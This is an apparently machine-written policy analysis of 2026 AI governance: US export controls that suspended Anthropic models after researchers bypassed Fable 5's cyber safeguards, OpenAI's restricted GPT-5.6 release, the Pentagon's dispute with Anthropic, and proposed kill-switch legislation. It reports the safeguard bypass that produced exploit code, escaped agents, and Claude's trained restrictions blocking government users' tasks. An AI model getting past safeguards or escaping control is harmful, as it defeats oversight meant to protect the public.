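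Broader evidence also suggests that companies respond more to law than to codes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of foundation models became more transparent in 2024 but less so in 2025, the year of the first OECD reports. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta and xAI had never answered the OECD's questionnaire. Even with this legal pressure, the institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

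South Korean legislators are already trying to strengthen their Act. Members introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Another, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.

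Such bills fit the government's plans fairly well. In November its AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, would get a separate law. A power to designate models would let South Korea act before an accident. It would also bring back the risk of abuse that the present law mostly avoids, unless parliament specified what evidence the government needed and let companies challenge a designation.

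## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and the suspension of two models

The United States has no federal law on frontier models like the European Union's or South Korea's, yet in June 2026 its government took two of them off the market by letter. Until then it had required little of developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of releasing it generally, the company gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them defend their systems. The Trump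 administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, then had to decide what to do about the next such model.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave officials 60 days to build a procedure along these lines:

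1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
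5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The government can test a covered model for 30 days after a company hands it over, and trusted partners can have it after that. The order sets no date for the public to get it. Many press reports described the 30 days as a wait before public release, an error that Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out soon after the signing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noticed that officials also have no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

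An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump dropped it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold off and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The shorter period matters commercially because a developer may release a new version of its model in less than 90 days.

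The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or had begun to improve itself. Signatories to the European code must assess both dangers. The Congressional Research Service also found that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up to coordinate fixing software flaws.

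The administration's defenders often cite the last clause of section 3, which rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

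### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested these filters before the release with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

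Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

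At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required the company to obtain an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

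That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that a narrow flaw of this kind did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

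To assess how serious the flaw was, Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report using other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June that backed the company and asked the government to lift the restrictions.

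Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained suspended. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

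Accounts of the episode differ on its length, and in a few, Mythos 5 is confused with April's Mythos model. Going by the dates, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public had access to Fable 5 for three days before losing it for about 19.

### The legal basis and the terms of return

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter.

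Mayer Brown considers this use of the provisions novel in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated access to the model as an export, even though customers abroad only exchange text with Anthropic's servers and never receive the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. The firm does accept that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

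Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act, whether competitors' models had the same ability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a hearing in July. No interagency review took place, and Kessler said none was required because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-offs that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026).

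One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Since Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a court may never have to decide whether they were lawful, which would leave the government free to make the same argument about the next model.

Anthropic got its models back on conditions. Lutnick's 30 June letter, as Spencer Fane describes it, records three commitments by the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

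Anthropic's own list of promises is more detailed. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, contribute computing power, and quickly report significant new ways around its filters. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic published them on the day it got its newest products back, and outsiders cannot check the bargain because its full terms are secret.

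### GPT-5.6 and the approval that officials deny giving

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same intervention. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

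The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI gave the government the names of the participants, and the administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Sol, the strongest of the three versions, as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but opposed it as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from network defenders.

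The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on 9 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted". GovConWire reported, however, that a week earlier Lutnick had written on social media that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

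| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status when the government stepped in | On public sale | With selected partners | Unreleased |
| Instrument | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request |
| Stated penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil | None |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody until 26 June, then approved organisations | Approved partners |
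| Length of restriction | 18 days | 18 days, eased after 14 | 13 days |

The Center for American Progress takes OpenAI's cooperation as evidence that the Anthropic directive had frightened OpenAI. But according to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. The directive probably did make OpenAI less willing to refuse the request on 25 June.

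### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

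Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the document under a records request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to large companies. The omission is odd because a directive like the one in June could not recall an open-weight model after its release.

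The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5.

On 4 December the White House announced the latest agreement, in which American AI developers committed to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). An outside audit would add a check that the June order lacks. Its value will depend on who picks the auditor and whether anyone beyond the companies and the White House can read the findings.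 The United States now has a secret framework, a promise of standards, and an export-control power that Commerce has used once and expressly kept available.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system but argues that together they do. The government sets the standard, decides who gets early access, and influences when the public can use the models. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House whose politics are quite different from Conner's, also thought as soon as the order appeared that it laid the groundwork for a licensing regime. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond was less worried about that and welcomed the order.

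A Just Security article published before the suspension focused more on what the companies stood to gain. It argued that the order gives the White House and a few large developers joint control over who can use the newest models, and that a large company confident of its access to officials may prefer private deals to a law that binds everyone. The article also predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without statutory authority. Commerce did claim statutory authority for the suspension, which ended in less than three weeks.

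For those 18 days in June the word "licensing" was literally correct, since Lutnick's letter required a licence. For everyone else, whether the word fits depends on what would happen to a company that ignored the voluntary process. Kessler more or less answered this at the July hearing, when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global reported Kessler's reply that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer bypassed the order's procedure, and that companies now understood this. A company that skips the process risks an export ban, so its lawyers would not consider the process voluntary.

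The US system is still narrower than a licensing law, because it seems to apply only to models with strong cyber abilities. It is also weaker, because it rests on a reading of export law that a court might reject if a company challenged it. The closest parallel is China's filing system for chatbots, whose rules, unlike the US ones, are public.

**The danger was real.** Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and than nearly all human experts. Only safeguards keep users of Fable 5 from those same abilities. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards, and they may not have known how broadly the technique worked. A needless suspension would deprive customers of a product for a while, but if officials waited and the flaw was broad, attackers around the world might have had the best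 hacking tool yet built. Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, so it could restore access as soon as the worry passed. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

This is a good argument for a stop of a few days, but a less convincing one for a stop of 18. By Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department, and government testers could have tried the same prompts on GPT-5.5 themselves. If they got the same results, the remaining two weeks produced a filter against a technique of little use to attackers and a set of promises about future models. Officials may have had classified reasons for waiting. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, but did not say what it had found.

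### Speed and expertise

Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening. No other government covered so far has acted as fast against a frontier model. The European Commission has had stronger formal powers since August, but by early December it was still deciding whether to open investigations into agents that had escaped during the summer.

The government acted quickly because it skipped nearly every step at which someone might have objected. Export law was also poorly suited to the problem because it sorts users by nationality. Read literally, the directive would have barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 to check its own software, but would not have stopped an American criminal from using it for an attack. The directive also took the model away from defenders, and Axios reported that the loss had hampered the cyber capabilities of US allies.

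Export controls can interfere with a developer's internal work, which most rules on release and most of the codes and laws in earlier sections do not affect. Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, so the directive barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. In this case the interference was based on nationality and was apparently a side effect.

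The evidence on expertise is mixed. The people who tested the models seem to have been competent. But Kessler told Congress that risk assessment is CAISI's job, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. Both views could be right, since a very good safeguard might still be too weak for such a capable model. CAISI's opinion was also made public by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. It would help to know what CAISI had told Lutnick by 12 June.

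Other agencies are worse equipped. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on risks from AI. Hammond wanted a civilian body such as CAISI to run the core of the testing, with the NSA still involved, partly because foreign customers may be reluctant to buy a model that has first passed through an American spy agency.

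Officials and companies also had no common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find the technique

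By Anthropic's account, the June flaw would score low on the first two measures. There is less public evidence on the other two. A scale written by the companies will probably reflect their own idea of acceptable risk. But if officials had agreed to one beforehand, both sides could at least have argued about the same four numbers on 12 June.

### Secrecy and favouritism

Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers could see the NSA's test questions, they could train their models to do badly on them, and the questions might themselves teach people how to attack networks. But neither reason requires the threshold to be secret. Ball pointed out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not be able to find out whether the model they are training is covered. Hammond suggested that the NSA keep its test private but let anyone submit a model to be scored, so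 that developers could learn whether their models were covered without seeing the questions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally, and there are grounds to suspect that they did not in Anthropic's case. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Officials threatened it with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI. The original warning came from Amazon, which develops its own AI models, although it also sells access to Anthropic's and so lost business when they went offline. At the hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the directive and would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

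Most of this can be explained without favouritism. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about its flaw, so a request might have been too slow. A request was enough for GPT-5.6 because it was not yet in public use. OpenAI's model also stayed restricted for 13 days despite having no reported flaw, which is not obviously lenient. Allies of the administration have denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Favouritism is possible, but the public evidence does not prove it.

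The arrangement would make real favouritism easy to hide, though. Conner gives the example of an administration that approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. The order has no criteria for trusted partners that would prevent this, and outsiders might not hear of it. Even if officials are honest, a large company that has read the framework can plan its release around it, while a small one has to guess what it says.

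Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have strengthened both the company's case against the June directive and the government's case for issuing it. Under it, Lutnick could have ordered a stop of a few days based on Amazon's report and given Anthropic the evidence in writing. He would then have had to persuade someone independent before extending the stop. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create such a power.

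## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how its models may be used

Anthropic was already in court against the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, when the Commerce Department took the company's models offline in June 2026. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the use of its models from its contract terms. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether Hegseth acted lawfully.

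### From contract terms to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects a target and fires without a person making the decision.

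In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

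Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and the Center for American Progress reports that it signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. The speed of the deal shows that the Pentagon had another supplier available, which weakens any claim that it had to compel Anthropic.

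### What the Defense Production Act could compel

An Anthropic executive who attended the meeting described the threat to use the Act in a sworn statement, and the government did not dispute the account. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has decided how far the Act reaches in a case like this.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets a president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. A president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers relied on another part of the Act, which lets officials demand information from industry.

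The government could most easily compel access to an existing model. Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon, so an order to keep supplying the Pentagon ahead of other customers would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act.

The question of usage terms is harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and that the Act lets a president allocate services on whatever conditions defence requires.

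**Training** would probably be the hardest thing for the government to compel. A version of Claude retrained to follow instructions it now refuses would be a new product, and the same rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could also argue that the government was dictating what its model expresses, which would raise a free-speech question.

Model weights, the trained parameters, might count as a product that the government can allocate. But the Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so taking the weights outright would probably need another law. The Pentagon also had little need to take them, because it and its contractors already run Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot see into, alter or shut down. It lacked permission for two uses, and perhaps a model that would carry them out.

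### What the designation does

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes, which is why there are two court cases. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts and subcontracts for sensitive information technology. A defence contractor that builds Claude into a military product therefore has to remove it. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

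Neither statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as the government's lawyers later conceded. The order still hurt Anthropic while companies tried to work out what it meant. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

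| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
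| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public.

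Much of her evidence came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, which Hegseth did not obtain. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here".

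Lin also found the security case weak. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government produced no evidence that it could. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and decides when to install a new one. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

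### The ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

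In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. The majority relied on Claude's behavior. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation.

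The court also read the statute broadly. It reasoned that to "manipulate" a system could mean to control it skilfully, without any bad motive, so what mattered was what Anthropic did, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would now count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

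The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The findings on speech are harder to reconcile. Amodei refused the contract term in a public statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Lin's explanation is more persuasive for the broadest measures, since a disagreement about weapons does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The Washington court was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a refused contract term is a more plausible reason for that.

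### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

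For now, Anthropic is in much the same position as in April, when MeriTalk described the effect of the first split between the courts. Anthropic cannot take Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government argues that elected officials decide how the country uses lawful force, and a supplier should not have a veto. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The government also has a practical argument. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If his account is right, that arrangement would not have worked during an attack.

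The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the prohibited uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, though officials could still object to a company setting them.

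This is a good argument for buying from another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so and offered to help with the handover. The argument also gives some support to the narrower designation, because Claude could still be in a contractor's product after the Pentagon ends its own contract with Anthropic. It does not support a ban across the civilian government.

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets. A developer is well placed to know how its model fails, though the Pentagon can run its own tests. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain a person's location records, purchases and public posts. Few agencies have the staff to combine such records for millions of people, but a model could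 do it cheaply. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this wherever the law does not yet prohibit it.

Anthropic's strongest claim is that it may refuse to take part, but a supplier's refusal does little to protect citizens. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not detect a breach of its terms, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. A company could also misuse this freedom, for instance by refusing to support the lawful defence of an ally whose government it disliked. Refusal would be more effective if every leading developer imposed the same restriction, but a few executives would then be setting military policy.

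### Control that serves whoever holds office

The Pentagon wanted the model for its own use, whereas most worries about state control concern a government that keeps a model from the public. One of the limits it wanted removed protected citizens from surveillance, which an official who wished to stay in power could use against opponents and journalists. There is no evidence that the Pentagon planned this, but the clause it demanded would have let whoever ran the department decide whether to carry out such surveillance, as far as the law allowed.

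The evidence that politics affected the decision is also stronger than in the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where the evidence of favouritism was mostly circumstantial. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in the post that announced the ban, and Michael's memo cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to distrust it. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

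The Brennan Center thinks the dispute was a warning to the industry about how far the administration will go against firms that refuse its demands. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

Still, the courts limited what officials could do. Lin stopped the government-wide ban within a month, and Anthropic went on criticising the government and selling to other customers. Officials were also less hostile in practice than in public. By April they were discussing with Anthropic how to use its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

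The Washington ruling matters more for the future because, if it stands, a defence secretary will be able to exclude a supplier without showing that it intends harm. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but judges defer heavily to such findings. A later administration of either party could use the same power against a developer whose terms it disliked.

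Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by legislation. A statutory ban on AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans would bind OpenAI as well as Anthropic and still apply after the next election. If Congress allowed autonomous weapons under stated conditions, Anthropic could still decline to supply them, but the Pentagon would have a much better answer to the complaint that the law had not kept up with the technology.

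## Bills that would let the US government stop a model, and the argument for oversight by law

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the US government a power designed specifically for stopping frontier models. In June it had stopped one by stretching export law. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large companies to maintain a working way to shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The case for both bills starts from an old argument about pollution and other external harms, which holds that someone who bears only part of the damage will take more risk than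 everyone else would accept.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company would earn $2 billion by releasing a new model, and the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. If that happens, the company can lose at most what it is worth, say $850 billion.

- The company's expected loss: 1/1,000 × $850 billion = $0.85 billion
- Society's expected loss: 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

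The company expects to gain $1.15 billion, so it releases the model. It would release it at any risk below 1 in 425. If it had to count the whole $10 trillion against its $2 billion, it would release the model only at a risk below 1 in 5,000.

This calculation leaves out what customers gain. If the model is worth $18 billion to them beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $20 billion, and the release is worthwhile despite an expected loss of $10 billion. The company ignores most of that benefit too. The calculation therefore shows that companies' decisions are a poor guide to the public interest when the possible harm far exceeds what they could pay for, not that they always release too much. The FRONTIER Act is meant to account for both benefit and harm, because its test for adequate safeguards is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

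The public also has to take the 1 in 1,000 figure on trust, because the developer ran the tests and saw the near misses. If the developer's own staff put the risk at 1 in 500 and it publishes a much lower figure, customers, insurers and officials have little to check that figure against. The developer may not know the true risk either, but it will usually be the first to learn that the estimated risk has risen.

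### Liability, insurance and mistaken stops

Liability is the usual remedy for external harm, and it works when the company can pay. A firm worth $850 billion could pay for a $1 billion accident many times over, if the victims could prove what caused it. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which counts a risk as catastrophic from $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. At that level, the calculation above gives little reason for a special power, though compensation cannot undo a death. The calculation gives a much stronger reason when a rare disaster would bankrupt the company. Some legal scholars want courts to award heavy punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been large ones, while the company can still pay. That would help if small accidents come first.

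Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the risk its model poses. A fair premium for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm is $10 billion, so the company would have to make the model safer until the premium fell below what the release earned. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, and insurers have no record of past AI disasters to estimate the odds from. Partial cover could still help, because an insurer with $50 billion at stake would want to inspect the safeguards.

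Stopping a good model is also costly. Suppose the $20 billion of benefit arrives over a year. A 90-day stop then costs about $5 billion. If it leads to a fix that removes the 1-in-1,000 risk, it saves an expected $10 billion, so officials break even if they stop one harmless model for every dangerous one. An 18-day stop costs about $1 billion, so if it led to the same fix, officials could be wrong nine times out of ten and still break even. These figures are invented, but with other figures too, a government that knows little can justify a short stop much more easily than a long one.

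Officials generally know less than developers. That is a stronger reason to make developers hand over evidence, and to have specialists read it, than to leave the decision with the company. An inspector can find a crack in a wing without being able to design an aircraft. But someone has to employ the specialists, and the two bills differ a good deal on that.

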